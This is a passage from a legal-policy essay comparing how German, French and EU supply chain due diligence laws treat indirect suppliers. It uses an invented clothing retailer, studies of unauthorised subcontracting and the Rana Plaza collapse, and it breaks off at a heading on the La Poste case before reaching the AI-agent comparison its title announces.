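# How German, French and EU supply chain laws handle indirect suppliers, and what this suggests for chains of AI agents

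## Suppliers, tiers and the idea of due diligence

Germany, France and the European Union have each passed a law to make large companies look for harm to people and the environment in their supply chains, and act on what they find. This is usually called due diligence. A supply chain is the series of businesses that turn raw material into a finished product. For a cotton shirt, it runs roughly from a farm to a mill that spins yarn, a mill that weaves the yarn into fabric, a factory that cuts and sews, and finally a shop. The three laws describe due diligence in fairly similar terms, but they differ on how far down the chain companies must carry it out, especially for suppliers with whom they have no contract.

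### Tiers, and a worked example

A supplier's tier is the number of contracts between it and the buyer. A tier-one, or direct, supplier sells to the buyer, a tier-two supplier sells to a tier-one supplier, and so on. Suppliers from tier two down are called indirect. The same supplier can be in different tiers for different buyers. A fabric mill can be tier two for a retailer that buys finished shirts and tier one for a brand that buys its own cloth.

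Take an invented clothing retailer and part of its chain:

- The retailer has 6,000 employees and a turnover of 2 billion euros. (Size matters because each of the laws applies only to companies above a certain size.)
- It buys from a garment maker that it has used for eight years. This is tier one.
- The garment maker gives one rush order to a sewing workshop, tier two, without telling the retailer. The workshop keeps its fire exits locked.
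- The garment maker gets its cloth from a fabric mill, also tier two.
- The fabric mill buys yarn from a spinning mill, tier three, that uses bonded labour: people work there to pay off a debt and cannot leave until they have.

The retailer can see neither the workshop nor the spinning mill, but for different reasons. The garment maker quietly passed on to the workshop the job that the retailer pays the garment maker to do. The spinning mill may not be hiding. It makes yarn, and the retailer learns about it only by getting the garment maker to ask the fabric mill.

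### Why buyers lose sight of tier two

Unauthorized subcontracting is common, at least in clothing. The best numbers come from *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, by Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, which covers 32,477 orders that an Asian middleman handled for 30 buyers and 226 factories between October 2013 and May 2014. The middleman kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection. During routine quality checks, it recorded which orders had gone to a factory off the list, and 36.4 percent had. Suppliers faced no penalty and told the checkers where the work was, so the count is probably accurate for this middleman. The rate may not hold across the industry, because most of the buyers were lesser-known North American brands. Orders for major brands were about eight percentage points less likely to go to a factory off the list.

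When a buyer paid 25 percent less than the factory's usual price, the chance that the order went to an unauthorised factory rose by about 9 percent (some three percentage points). Orders with more time were also more likely to go to an unauthorised factory, which fits with basic products having the longest lead times. So the rush order in the example is possible but not typical.

Caro and colleagues built a simple statistical model from each factory's past record and the features of each order. For more than 82 percent of later orders, it correctly predicted whether the order would stay at the factory. Without the factory's record, accuracy fell to between 51 and 67 percent, not much better than always guessing that the order would stay. A separate model for suppliers with no record did somewhat better, at 63 to 80 percent. A buyer that tracks where its orders go can therefore predict most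 of these moves, but it has much less information to work from without those records.

With inputs such as yarn, the obstacle is more often the number of suppliers, since a large company can have thousands in its first tier alone. A contract also gives the buyer a right to question only the firm that signed it. And a garment maker has a commercial reason not to name its mills, because a buyer who knows them could buy from them directly.

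### Harm in the deeper tiers

Nobody has a good measure of how much harm occurs below tier one. The closest is an estimate in *Ending child labour, forced labour and human trafficking in global supply chains*, a joint report by the ILO (the UN's labour agency), the OECD, the IOM and UNICEF. The report combined child labour surveys with 2015 tables of trade between industries and estimated that, depending on the region, 28 to 43 percent of the child labour behind exports was in earlier stages of the supply chain, such as farming and raw material extraction.

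That leaves more than half in the exporting industries themselves, so by this estimate the harm is not mostly upstream. But the tables group suppliers by industry, not by contract. A sewing workshop that takes overflow from a sewing factory is presumably counted in the same industry as the factory. If so, the true share beyond tier one is higher than the estimate. The method also assumes that a unit of output uses the same amount of child labour whether it is exported or sold at home, and the four bodies themselves urge caution.

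Harm collects in deeper tiers partly because nobody is looking there. *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* (Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly, 2015) surveyed 479 factories in two sub-districts of Dhaka, Bangladesh, and classed 32 percent as informal subcontractors. These were not registered with the government, trade associations or foreign brands, yet 91 percent of them produced at least partly for export. WSR Network reviewed the study's data and methods and rejected its wider argument that Bangladesh's factory inspection programmes miss most workers. By its count, the two main programmes covered more than 70 percent of garment workers, and 89 percent with the government's inspections added. The two sides disagree partly because one counts factories and the other counts workers, and unregistered workshops can be small.

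The collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka on 24 April 2013 made all this a matter for legislators. The building housed five garment factories, and at least 1,134 people died, according to the ILO's *Bangladesh, Rana Plaza and beyond*. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before. Managers reportedly threatened to withhold a month's pay from workers who refused to come in, according to the UN Global Compact, the United Nations' initiative for businesses. The authorities had already closed the building as unsafe, and the people inside were working on urgent orders, according to the Accountability Research Center's *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023).

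Major brands with production in the building said they had placed no orders with those factories. This may have been true for many of them. Suppliers told buyers about a subcontractor only when it was on an authorised list, according to IESE Insight, which is published by the business school where one of the subcontracting study's authors teaches. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Rana Plaza* calls this hidden subcontracting "indirect sourcing" and credits it with helping Bangladesh become the world's second largest garment producer.

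### Due diligence in the UN Guiding Principles

Legislators who wanted to respond had a ready-made concept to hand. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council had endorsed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), 31 principles that John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on the subject, had developed over six years. They are not binding law. They set out what the UN expects of every company, whatever its size, and at their centre is a process with four steps:

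1. Identify. The company works out how its own activities and its business relationships harm people or could do so, and consults the people affected.
2. Prevent or mitigate. It gives somebody inside the company the responsibility and the budget to deal with the problem, and takes action.
3. Track. It checks whether the action worked, with evidence from outside as well as inside the company.
4. Account. It tells the public, and especially the people who raised concerns, what it has done.

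Due diligence is ongoing. A company should reassess its risks before it enters a new market or takes on a new supplier, when conditions in a country change, and periodically even if nothing has changed.

"Risk" here means risk to people, whereas in ordinary corporate risk management it means risk to the company. Severity counts for more than probability, and it depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. Locked fire exits, for example, are a severe risk even though a fire in any given year is unlikely, because many people would die in one.

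### Causing harm, contributing to it, being linked to it

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official United Nations guide to the Principles, gives examples of each kind of involvement.

A company causes harm when its own activity does the damage, for instance by exposing its factory workers to hazards without safety equipment. It should stop the harm and remedy the damage.

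A company contributes to harm when its conduct helps or pushes another party to cause it. The guide's example is a buyer that changes its product requirements at the last minute without adjusting the price or deadline, so the supplier breaks labour standards to deliver. The buyer should end its own contribution, take part in the remedy, and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the behaviour of the firm causing the harm.

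A company is linked to harm when the harm is tied to its products through a business relationship but the company neither caused nor contributed to it. The guide gives the example of a retailer whose clothing supplier breaks its contract by subcontracting embroidery to children working at home. The retailer should still use its leverage to stop this from happening again. It does not have to provide the children with a remedy, though it may choose to.

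In the example chain, the workshop causes the danger by locking its exits. The retailer is at least linked to that danger, because the workshop sews its clothes. If the retailer made the order urgent by changing the design late and refusing to move the delivery date, it has probably contributed to the danger and should help to compensate anyone who gets hurt. If the order was urgent because the garment maker took on more work than it could sew, the retailer is only linked. The retailer's responsibility differs between the two cases because of what it did, since the workshop's place in the chain is the same.

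Linkage looks like the better description for the spinning mill. The retailer's prices might add to the pressure on the mill, but only through the garment maker and the fabric mill, and this effect would be very hard to show.

### Why the Principles set no limit by tier

All of this applies however many contracts lie between the company and the harm. The Principles define a company's business relationships to include "entities in its value chain", and the guide adds that this covers indirect relationships beyond the first tier. The phrase "directly linked", which the Principles use for the third kind of involvement, can mislead. "Directly" means that the harm is tied to the product, not that the company has a contract with whoever does the harm. Ruggie (2016) confirmed this in a letter to the head of the ILO, which refers to harm linked to a company through supply chain relationships "at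 whatever tier".

One can see why he wanted it that way. A worker in debt bondage is no better off for being three contracts away from the shop. If responsibility stopped at tier one, a company could also avoid it by putting another firm between itself and the supplier.

The task is also limited in other ways. A company need only consider harm connected with its own products, so the retailer need not investigate the fabric mill's work for other customers. If a company has too many suppliers to check, it should start where severe harm is most likely, judging by the country, the product or the supplier's circumstances. The retailer can do this without knowing the spinning mill's name, since it can find out whether bonded labour is common in the region's mills. Not knowing about abuse is a weak excuse if the company should reasonably have known. If it could not have foreseen the abuse, outsiders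 will judge it by how quickly and well it responds.

The company's options then depend on its leverage. The retailer has some leverage over a garment maker it has bought from for eight years, and almost none over the spinning mill. It could build more by joining with other buyers or paying for training. If nothing works, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how that would affect the workers.

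This leaves much to judgment, which is workable in a voluntary standard. But a statute that imposes penalties or damages needs a boundary that companies can identify in advance, and any boundary will exclude some workers.

The French parliament faced this problem early. Auroi, Pompili and other deputies had expressly based an early bill on the UN Principles, and Frassa (2015), who reported on the legislation for the Senate's law committee, traced its inspiration to Rana Plaza. Yet one draft covered only suppliers over which a company had a "decisive influence". Deputies in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, objected in an amendment that this test would have missed the subcontractors involved in the Rana Plaza disaster. They wanted the duty to cover every company with which the buyer had a business relationship.

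Debates like this one produced three boundaries. France's duty of vigilance law of 27 March 2017 (the French law) covers suppliers and subcontractors with which the company has an "established commercial relationship". Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act of 2021 (the German Act), in force since January 2023, generally expects a company to look into an indirect supplier once it has "substantiated knowledge" of a possible violation there. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 (the EU Directive), which the EU narrowed in 2026, applies to a "chain of activities" that extends beyond tier one. Member states were still turning it into national law when Anti-Slavery International's *Transposition Guide* came out in September 2026.

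The retailer needs to know when it must act on the workshop with the locked fire exits and when it must act on the spinning mill.

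## Germany's Supply Chain Act and "substantiated knowledge"

Under the German Act, the retailer's duties towards the workshop and the spinning mill depend mostly on what it knows. A company must check its own operations and its direct suppliers every year. It must check an indirect supplier when it has "substantiated knowledge" (*substantiierte Kenntnis*), which the Act defines as actual indications that a violation is possible. Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much information this requires.

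The Act applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany, including foreign companies with a German branch. In 2023, the Act's first year, the threshold was 3,000. Suppose the retailer is German and enough of its 6,000 employees work in Germany for the Act to apply.

### Who is direct and who is indirect

Section 2 of Germany's Supply Chain Act, the *Gesetz über die unternehmerischen Sorgfaltspflichten zur Vermeidung von Menschenrechtsverletzungen in Lieferketten* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2021), defines direct and indirect suppliers. A direct supplier is a party to a contract for goods or services whose supplies are necessary for making the company's product, or for providing or using the service. An indirect supplier is any other business whose supplies are necessary for the same purposes. The supply chain starts with the extraction of raw materials, so it includes the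 cotton farm.

The government explains how it reads "substantiated knowledge" in CSR in Deutschland's *FAQ on the Supply Chain Act* (2025), last updated in November 2025. The economics ministry, the labour ministry and the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), which enforces the Act, compile the answers together, according to BAFA's *Questions and answers on the Supply Chain Act*. Courts need not follow the answers, but they show what a company can expect from BAFA.

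On this reading, only the contract determines whether a supplier is direct or indirect. If the fabric mill ships cloth straight to the retailer's warehouse because the garment maker asked it to, the mill is still an indirect supplier. "Necessary" covers even office supplies, though a company may give those a low priority.

A purchasing company over which the retailer has decisive influence counts as part of the retailer's own business, so the garment maker remains a direct supplier when the retailer buys through it. If the retailer buys through an independent trading house instead, the trading house is the direct supplier, and every factory behind it is indirect, including the garment maker that the retailer has used for eight years.

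Section 5(1) limits how far a company can exploit this. If a company abusively arranges its relationship with a direct supplier, or enters into a sham transaction, to avoid its duties, the indirect supplier counts as a direct one. Markant, a retail trade group, gives the example of a special-purpose supplier improperly placed in between. The rule would apply if the retailer set up a shell firm to sign the garment maker's contracts. Using a trading house that really finds factories and checks quality is harder to call abusive, even if the retailer likes the legal effect, because the rule depends on the company's purpose. The rule also does not cover the workshop, because the garment maker moved that order without the retailer's involvement.

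### The yearly analysis

Once a year, the retailer must analyse the human rights and environmental risks in its own business and at its direct suppliers. It must then weigh and prioritise the risks and pass the results to decision-makers, such as the board or the purchasing department.

Under the Act, a risk exists when the facts make a breach of one of its prohibitions sufficiently probable. Twelve prohibitions concern human rights, including those on child labour, forced labour, withholding an adequate wage and ignoring local workplace safety law. The environmental list is narrower and comes from three treaties on mercury, persistent chemicals and hazardous waste.

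When the retailer finds a risk at the garment maker, it must take preventive measures without delay. These include choosing suppliers with the risk in mind, training, checks, and a contractual promise from the garment maker to meet the retailer's expectations and address them further along the chain. If a violation has happened, the retailer must act to end or reduce it. If it cannot end the violation soon, it needs a plan with a timetable. It must end the relationship only if the violation is very serious, the plan has failed, and no milder measure is left.

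The yearly analysis goes no further than direct suppliers, but section 5(4) requires an extra one when a company must expect a significantly changed or expanded risk "in the supply chain", for instance because it launches a new product. In the FAQ on CSR in Deutschland, the ministries take this to mean the whole chain, including indirect suppliers, as far as the new risks obviously lie with them. If the retailer adds a line of cotton bedding, it may therefore have to look at spinning mills before anyone has reported a problem at one. I think the Act's wording supports the ministries, since it defines the supply chain as including indirect suppliers, although a company could object that section 5(1) describes the analysis as covering only its own business and direct suppliers.

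How much a company must do at any point depends on what is "appropriate", and section 3(2) gives four criteria:

1. the nature and extent of the company's business;
2. its ability to influence whoever directly causes the risk or violation;
3. how severe a violation would typically be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely it is;
4. how the company itself contributed to the risk or violation.

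The ministries call this a duty of effort. BAFA judges a company's decision by what the company could have known at the time. A company that weighed the criteria plausibly has complied, even if workers later come to harm.

The fourth criterion is narrower than the UN Guiding Principles, which also expect a company to use its leverage over harm to which it is merely linked. Section 4(2) of the Act limits risk management to risks that the company caused or contributed to. The ministries read "contributed" broadly. For example, when several companies order from the same factory, each of them contributes. On that reading, the retailer probably contributes to the danger in the workshop by having its shirts sewn there, whatever the reason for the rush. It is much less clear whether buying shirts also contributes to bonded labour two tiers further up.

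### The four steps

Section 9(3) sets out what happens when a company has actual indications that make a violation at an indirect supplier appear possible. It must then, without undue delay:

1. carry out a risk analysis, as it would for a direct supplier;
2. take appropriate preventive measures towards the party causing the problem, such as checks, support, or an industry initiative that the company has joined;
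3. draw up and carry out a plan to prevent, end or minimise the violation;
4. update its public human rights policy statement, if necessary.

A company must start an analysis once a violation appears possible, even without the "sufficient probability" that the Act requires for a risk. The company then uses the analysis to find out whether the suspicion is justified.

The requirements for the plan are also looser than for a direct supplier. Section 9(3) does not require a timetable, and it lets the company aim to minimise a violation it cannot end. This makes sense when the company has no contract with the supplier, but it also makes a weak plan harder to fault.

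### What counts as an actual indication

In CSR in Deutschland's FAQ, the ministries say that opinions and rumours alone do not count as substantiated knowledge. The information must contain at least "a verifiable nugget of fact". It can come from the company's own findings, from BAFA, or from a complaint, since the Act requires a complaints procedure that is open to people at indirect suppliers. A report on poor human rights conditions in a production region can also count, as can the fact that a supplier works in a high-risk sector.

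The Act's explanatory memorandum goes at least as far. Werner, in *Von UN-Bericht zur Unternehmenspflicht*, a briefing from the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that under the memorandum, information about a poor human rights situation in a region or industry is enough for substantiated knowledge. Werner also reports that BAFA's guidance on risk analysis recommends that companies look at indirect suppliers as early as possible.

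Press and NGO reports give a company substantiated knowledge only if the whole industry knows of them or somebody has passed them on to it. An article in a local newspaper that nobody in the trade has read therefore counts only if, say, a campaigner emails it to the retailer. BAFA's guidance papers also count, because the ministries expect a company's human rights officer to notice new ones.

A company cannot easily claim ignorance when one of its departments had the information. The ministries apply the general legal principles that treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, and they combine what different parts of a corporate group know. They also expect companies to organise themselves so that information reaches the people who need it. If the retailer's quality inspector hears about the workshop, the retailer will struggle to defend itself by saying that its human rights officer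 did not.

### How specific the information must be

According to the ministries, a violation can be "possible" even when it is less than 50 percent likely, and the information need not itself point to a particular supplier. The test is whether an employee of average experience, in a company with properly organised risk management, would consider a violation in the supply chain possible.

An important limit is that the company must be able to locate the risk in its own supply chain with reasonable effort, using methods its industry recognises. The more specific the suspicion, the more effort it must make. A report about spinning mills in the district where the retailer's cloth comes from justifies more work than a report that forced labour exists somewhere in cotton production. A list of named firms justifies still more. The United States keeps such a list under its Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention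 Act, and a company can compare it with the supplier names it has.

In their FAQ, the ministries raise the question of whether a company must actively look for violations at its indirect suppliers, but they do not answer yes or no. They write that a company has substantiated knowledge once indications of a possible violation exist and have reached its "sphere of control", where it can readily notice them. So a company need not investigate every tier on the chance of finding something, but it has to keep up with what others in its industry read and try to trace any suspicion it has. The ministries separately expect companies to work towards transparency in their supply chains, though a company that tries and fails for plausible reasons still complies.

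Commentators disagree on whether a general report alone can give a company substantiated knowledge. Werner also requires a concrete link. The Act's wording gives this some support, because section 9(3) concerns violations at indirect suppliers, and a business is an indirect supplier only if its supplies are necessary for the company's products. Abuse at a mill that has nothing to do with a retailer's shirts is therefore outside the rule, however severe. The Act's structure is another argument for requiring a link. If every report on a troubled region were enough, a clothing company would always have substantiated knowledge about most of its chain, and the limit on the yearly analysis would mean little.

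In April 2024, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations of corporate abuse, raised the opposite concern in *Exploring substantiated knowledge in the German Supply Chain Act*. It warned that companies might misread the Act as mainly requiring them to collect compliance statements from all their direct suppliers, which could draw resources away from places with more serious risks.

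Its figures suggest that outsiders can rarely tell exactly where in a supply chain a harm occurred. Of the allegations it examined, 32 percent concerned companies' own operations or direct suppliers, and 10 percent (29 cases) explicitly concerned indirect suppliers. In another 21 percent, the source did not specify the stage of the supply chain. The remaining 37 percent arose downstream, after the product or service had left the company, where, in the ministries' view, the Act imposes no duty. The figures cover only allegations that somebody made public, so they probably understate what happens in deep tiers. If a report had to name the buyer's own supplier before it counted, most of the 21 percent would be excluded.

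The ministries' reading seems the most workable of the three. The link to the company's supply chain has to exist, but the company may have to find out whether it does. What effort is reasonable remains open to argument, and a company that has never mapped its suppliers benefits from this reading. The labour ministry could settle some of this by issuing a regulation under section 9(4), but according to the FAQ, none is planned.

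### The workshop and the spinning mill

The workshop's locked exits are a violation under the Act if they break the safety law of the workshop's country and create a danger of accidents. The retailer has no contract with the workshop, so its yearly analysis does not have to cover the workshop. The analysis does cover the garment maker, and a careful retailer would use it to check whether the garment maker takes on more orders than it can sew.

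If one of the workshop's workers complains to the retailer, the retailer has substantiated knowledge and has to go through the four steps immediately. If an inspector instead notices that the shirts came from somewhere else, this shows only that the garment maker subcontracts. But if people in the trade know that unregistered workshops in the area are dangerous, an average compliance employee would probably consider a violation possible, and the retailer should find out where the shirts were sewn.

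The hardest case is a retailer that has noticed nothing but knows, as the industry does, that factories pass on orders without permission. Whether it could trace the problem with reasonable effort depends on its records. Caro and colleagues could predict most unauthorised subcontracting from a factory's history, so a retailer with good order data will find it harder to plead ignorance than one without. BAFA would have to argue that the industry recognises this kind of analysis as a method, which is far from certain.

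Once the duty applies, the criteria of appropriateness require a lot from the retailer, because the danger is severe and the retailer has real influence over the garment maker. It could insist that the exits stay open, or take the order back and allow more time. If it caused the rush by changing the design late, that also counts against it.

The spinning mill clearly violates the Act's ban on forced labour, which expressly includes debt bondage, so the question is what information the retailer has. If a well-known NGO report describes bonded labour in the region's mills, the retailer has an indication under the memorandum. Under the FAQ, it must then reasonably try to find out whether its yarn comes from there, starting with the garment maker and then the fabric mill. If it traces the yarn to the region, it probably has substantiated knowledge even without the mill's name. On Werner's reading,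 the report alone would not be enough for substantiated knowledge.

Bonded labour is a severe abuse, so the mill should rank high among the retailer's priorities. But the retailer has almost no influence there, so joining an industry initiative, an example given in section 9(3), might be all that is appropriate at first. If there is no report, complaint or change in its business, the retailer can comply with the Act for years without learning that the mill exists.

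### BAFA's powers and the fines

BAFA can open a case on its own initiative. It must also act when a person makes a substantiated claim that a company's breach of its duties has violated their rights, or is about to. These duties include those concerning indirect suppliers, so a bonded worker at the spinning mill could apply to BAFA, but would have to know that the retailer is at the other end of the chain.

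BAFA can summon people, enter the company's premises, inspect its records and order specific measures. It can also demand a corrective plan within three months. Companies must hand over information about indirect suppliers if they have it or if their existing contracts allow them to get it. BAFA can enforce its orders with penalty payments of up to 50,000 euros. A breach of the Act does not by itself give a victim a claim for damages.

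Fines come on top, for intentional or negligent breaches. The government wants to cut the list of offences with the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025), a bill that it sent to the Bundestag on 29 October 2025 as paper 21/2474. For indirect suppliers, the maximum fines for companies compare as follows:

| Breach | Act in force | Amendment bill |
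|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis after substantiated knowledge, or a late, wrong or incomplete one | 5 million euros | No fine |
| No plan to prevent, end or minimise the violation, or failure to carry it out | 8 million euros | 8 million euros, for human rights risks only |
| No complaints procedure open to people at indirect suppliers | 8 million euros | 8 million euros |
| No preventive measures towards the indirect supplier | No separate fine | No separate fine |

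Section 24 sets basic amounts of 500,000 and 800,000 euros, which a general rule on corporate fines multiplies by ten. The Act is harsher when a company fails to act on a violation at a direct supplier, with fines of up to 2 percent of turnover if its annual turnover exceeds 400 million euros. The retailer could be fined up to 40 million euros for ignoring a violation at the garment maker, and up to 8 million for having no plan for the workshop.

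The bill does not change section 9(3), so the duty to investigate would remain. BAFA could still order a company to carry out the analysis and back the order with a penalty payment, but it could no longer fine a company for skipping the analysis. To punish the retailer, it would have to prove that the retailer had substantiated knowledge and made no plan. That knowledge could be hard to prove without the analysis, because the analysis is where a company records what it knew. The government calls fines a last resort, to be used only after BAFA has dealt with the company.

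The bill also abolishes the annual public report on due diligence, retroactively to January 2023. The government estimates that this would save some 5,200 companies a total of about 4.1 million euros a year, or roughly 800 euros each. Companies would still have to keep internal records.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The cabinet adopted the bill on 3 September 2025. Without waiting for the Bundestag to pass it, the economics ministry, with the labour ministry's agreement, instructed BAFA to stop reviewing company reports and to impose fines only for particularly serious human rights violations. BAFA stopped reviewing reports on 1 October 2025. At the time, the ministries expected the amendment to take effect in early 2026.

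The Bundestag held a first reading of the bill in January 2026 but had still not voted on it by 19 August, according to *Reiche und die Lieferketten*, a report by the public broadcaster ZDF. The Act's longer list of offences was therefore still the law, but BAFA had instructions to apply roughly the bill's shorter list, and in some respects even less. For example, a missing complaints procedure carries a fine under both the Act and the bill, but it is hard to call a particularly serious human rights violation.

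BAFA is also short of staff. The economics ministry admitted to ZDF that 83 of the 101 posts planned for the supply chain department were filled, and that only 38 of those staff were working on supply chain control. Two people headed the department's eight units. In an internal letter, the ministry welcomed BAFA's use of supply chain staff in other areas. ZDF inferred from the letter and from unnamed insiders that the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, was hollowing out the Act on purpose, but the staffing numbers do not depend on that inference. The bill does not explain the shortage either, because the government states in it that ending the reports would not reduce the staff BAFA needs. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law at the University of Trier, told ZDF that a staff shortage becomes a rule-of-law problem once it puts enforcement in doubt.

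The retailer therefore has the same duties towards the workshop as in 2023, but BAFA is much less likely to contact it about them.

### Replacing the Act

The governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD had agreed to replace the Act with a law that implements the EU Directive. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026), an article in the newspaper taz, reports that in early July 2026 the coalition decided to adopt the EU rules unchanged. The new law would cover only companies with at least 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above 1.5 billion euros. According to the headline, that is 150 companies, compared with about 5,200 under the present Act. The retailer, with 6,000 employees and a turnover of 2 billion euros, would still be covered.

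The Normenkontrollrat, an independent body that reviews the cost of German legislation, had asked for a similar step in September 2025, urging the government to cut the Act down to the scope of the EU Directive immediately. The government refused at the time because the EU was still renegotiating the Directive. A clause in the Directive meant to stop member states from weakening existing protections remains a legal obstacle. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, a German campaign alliance, has commissioned a legal opinion on how Germany should implement the Directive.

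The coalition said it would act in autumn 2026, ahead of the EU deadline of July 2028, but no draft law appears to have become public by November. On 10 November, *JETZT*, a campaign page of the environmental group Robin Wood (Otten, 2026), asked supporters to write to the justice minister because her ministry was still deciding on companies' liability.

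## France's duty of vigilance and the "established commercial relationship"

The French law requires the largest French companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" for their own operations, the companies they control, and any supplier or subcontractor with which there is an "established commercial relationship". Whether it covers a supplier therefore depends on the supplier's business relationship with the buyer, not on what the buyer knows about conditions at the supplier. Courts have ordered at least two companies, the postal group La Poste and the energy group TotalEnergies, to complete their plans. No court appears to have settled whether "established commercial relationship" covers a supplier's supplier.

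### Who needs a plan and what goes in it

The rule is in article L.225-102-1 of the Commercial Code, which was numbered L.225-102-4 until the end of 2024. *Jugement rendu le 25 Juin 2026* (2026), from the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, the city's main civil court, contains the text in force. A company needs a vigilance plan if, at the end of two consecutive financial years, it has at least 5,000 employees including those of its French subsidiaries, or at least 10,000 including those of its foreign subsidiaries as well. Turnover does not matter. A large subsidiary needs no plan of its own if its parent's plan covers it. More than 270 companies fall under the law, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2025).

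In this section, the retailer is French and has 6,000 employees. It needs a plan if at least 5,000 of them work for the parent company or its French subsidiaries. If 4,000 do and the other 2,000 work for a Spanish subsidiary, it falls below both thresholds and doesn't need one. The rest of this section assumes that the retailer needs a plan.

The plan must contain reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights, to people's health and safety, and to the environment. Five are compulsory:

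1. a risk map, which identifies, analyses and ranks the risks;
2. procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, and the subcontractors and suppliers with which there is an established commercial relationship, in light of the risk map;
3. appropriate action to reduce risks or prevent serious harm;
4. an alert mechanism that collects reports of risks, which the company must draw up together with its trade unions;
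5. a scheme for monitoring the measures and judging whether they work.

The company publishes the plan in its annual management report, along with an account of how it carried the plan out. Since January 2024, certain companies that produce or sell farm and forest products have also had to include in their plans measures against deforestation linked to goods they import into France.

Besides the company itself and the companies it controls, the plan must cover suppliers with which the company has an established commercial relationship, but only for harmful activities tied to that relationship. If the garment maker runs a separate factory that sews only for other brands, the retailer's plan does not have to cover that factory, even though the retailer has an established relationship with the garment maker.

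France has no equivalent of BAFA. Anyone with a legal interest, such as a union or an environmental group, can send the company a formal notice. If the company has not complied after three months, they can ask the court to order compliance, and the court can add a penalty payment for delay. Under a law of December 2021, only the Paris court hears these cases. Parliament had also wanted a civil fine of up to 10 million euros, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, struck it out in 2017 because terms such as "human rights" were too broad to carry a punishment, as the deputies Dubost and Potier recall in their 2022 evaluation of the law for the Assemblée nationale. A second article, L.225-102-2, covers damages, which were at issue in the case against the cosmetics company Yves Rocher.

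Like the German Act, the law creates a duty of effort. Harm at a supplier does not by itself prove a breach. A claimant has to show that the plan was inadequate or that the company did not follow it.

### Where "established" comes from

Potier (2015), who had steered the original bill through the Assemblée, proposed the phrase "established commercial relationship" in *Amendement No CL48*. He wanted it to replace the draft's "decisive influence" test, because no single buyer has such influence over a subcontractor that several international groups share. He took the phrase from a Commercial Code rule on breaking off business relations (then article L.442-6, now L.442-1). Under that rule, a firm that suddenly drops an established partner may have to pay for the damage, because the partner had come to count on the orders.

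French courts had therefore been defining the phrase for years. Potier summarised their definition as a lasting relationship that each partner can reasonably expect to continue. It excludes occasional contractors but includes a succession of one-off contracts. Dubost and Potier add that the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, looks for a regular, significant and stable relationship but sets no minimum turnover. A 2016 decision of the Paris Court of Appeal held that no written contract is needed.

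The eight-year relationship between the retailer and the garment maker meets this easily, unless the retailer buys by competitive tender. The Court of Cassation treats the systematic use of tenders as a sign that a relationship is not established, even when the same firm keeps winning, because a firm that must bid each time cannot count on the next order. That reasoning suits the question of whether the firm deserved notice much better than the question of whether somebody should check its fire exits. The law professor Gérard Jazottes, whom Dubost and Potier cite, objects that applying it to vigilance would let a buyer ignore the risks at a subcontractor it chooses repeatedly.

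The phrase now serves a different purpose. The rule on breaking off relations protects the supplier, whereas the duty of vigilance protects the supplier's workers, its neighbours and the environment. The justice ministry told the two deputies that courts might therefore read the phrase more broadly here and consider how important the goods or subcontracted work are to the buyer. A single large contract could then count. The Treasury saw the opposite risk, that a new definition, such as one requiring a contract, would exclude the deeper parts of the chain. Some academics also worry that the test rewards companies for keeping their relationships short. The European Commission used the same test in its first draft of the EU Directive, but the EU later dropped the test.

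### The dispute over tier two

AFEP, which represents France's largest private companies, told the deputies that suppliers beyond tier one are outside the plan, and that companies apply the law that way. The definition Potier quoted supports this reading, because it requires that *each partner* expect the relationship to continue. A fabric mill that has never heard of the retailer has no such expectation. The justice ministry also made a practical argument for having some limit, which is that a company cannot take measures for all its partners when they may be innumerable, very remote or unconnected with its business.

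French law also requires companies that commission work to check that their contractors do not use illegal labour. In September 2025 the Court of Cassation held that this duty does not extend to the contractor's own subcontractor, because the client has no contract with it, according to CMS's *L'obligation de vigilance du maître d'ouvrage ne s'étend pas au sous-traitant*. But the 2017 law is a separate regime and uses the term "commercial relationship". Under the case law on breaking off commercial relationships, one can exist without a contract.

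Dubost and Potier read the law as covering the whole chain. They argue that Parliament chose the phrase "established commercial relationship" to include indirect subcontractors like those at Rana Plaza, whom a limit at tier one would leave out. Potier is well placed to explain what he meant, but his 2015 amendment supports this reading less than one might expect. He described the problem there as several buyers sharing one subcontractor, which leaves each with little influence. He did not mention tiers, and this problem can arise just as easily in tier one.

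The wording of the law gives some support for covering indirect suppliers. Potier's amendment covered suppliers with which *the company* maintains an established relationship, while the final text covers those with which such a relationship "is maintained", without specifying by whom. This leaves room at least for suppliers that deal with a subsidiary. One could also argue that a direct supplier's own long relationship is enough, such as a garment maker's with a fabric mill. But then the law would cover almost every regular supplier at any depth, and the word "established" would limit very little. In both the La Poste and the TotalEnergies judgments, the Paris court paraphrased the law as if the relationship had to be the company's own, but neither decision depended on this point.

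In Jazottes's view, if a subcontractor is free to use another subcontractor, the buyer has to consider that possibility as a risk in its vigilance plan. This applies even if the buyer has no established relationship with the second subcontractor.

I find this reading the most convincing because it does not stretch the word "relationship". Deciding to pass on an order is an activity of the garment maker, and it is tied to the retailer's shirts. But this reading gives less protection than full coverage would, because the second compulsory measure, regular assessment, applies only to suppliers with an established relationship. The retailer would have to assess how the garment maker subcontracts, but not each workshop.

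Dubost and Potier would rather drop tiers as a criterion, and mention one alternative, how much power the buyer has to dictate terms to its suppliers. They also recommend that the government define "established commercial relationship" more broadly by decree if the courts read it narrowly. When they wrote, no court had interpreted the phrase for this law.

### La Poste and its delivery subcontractors

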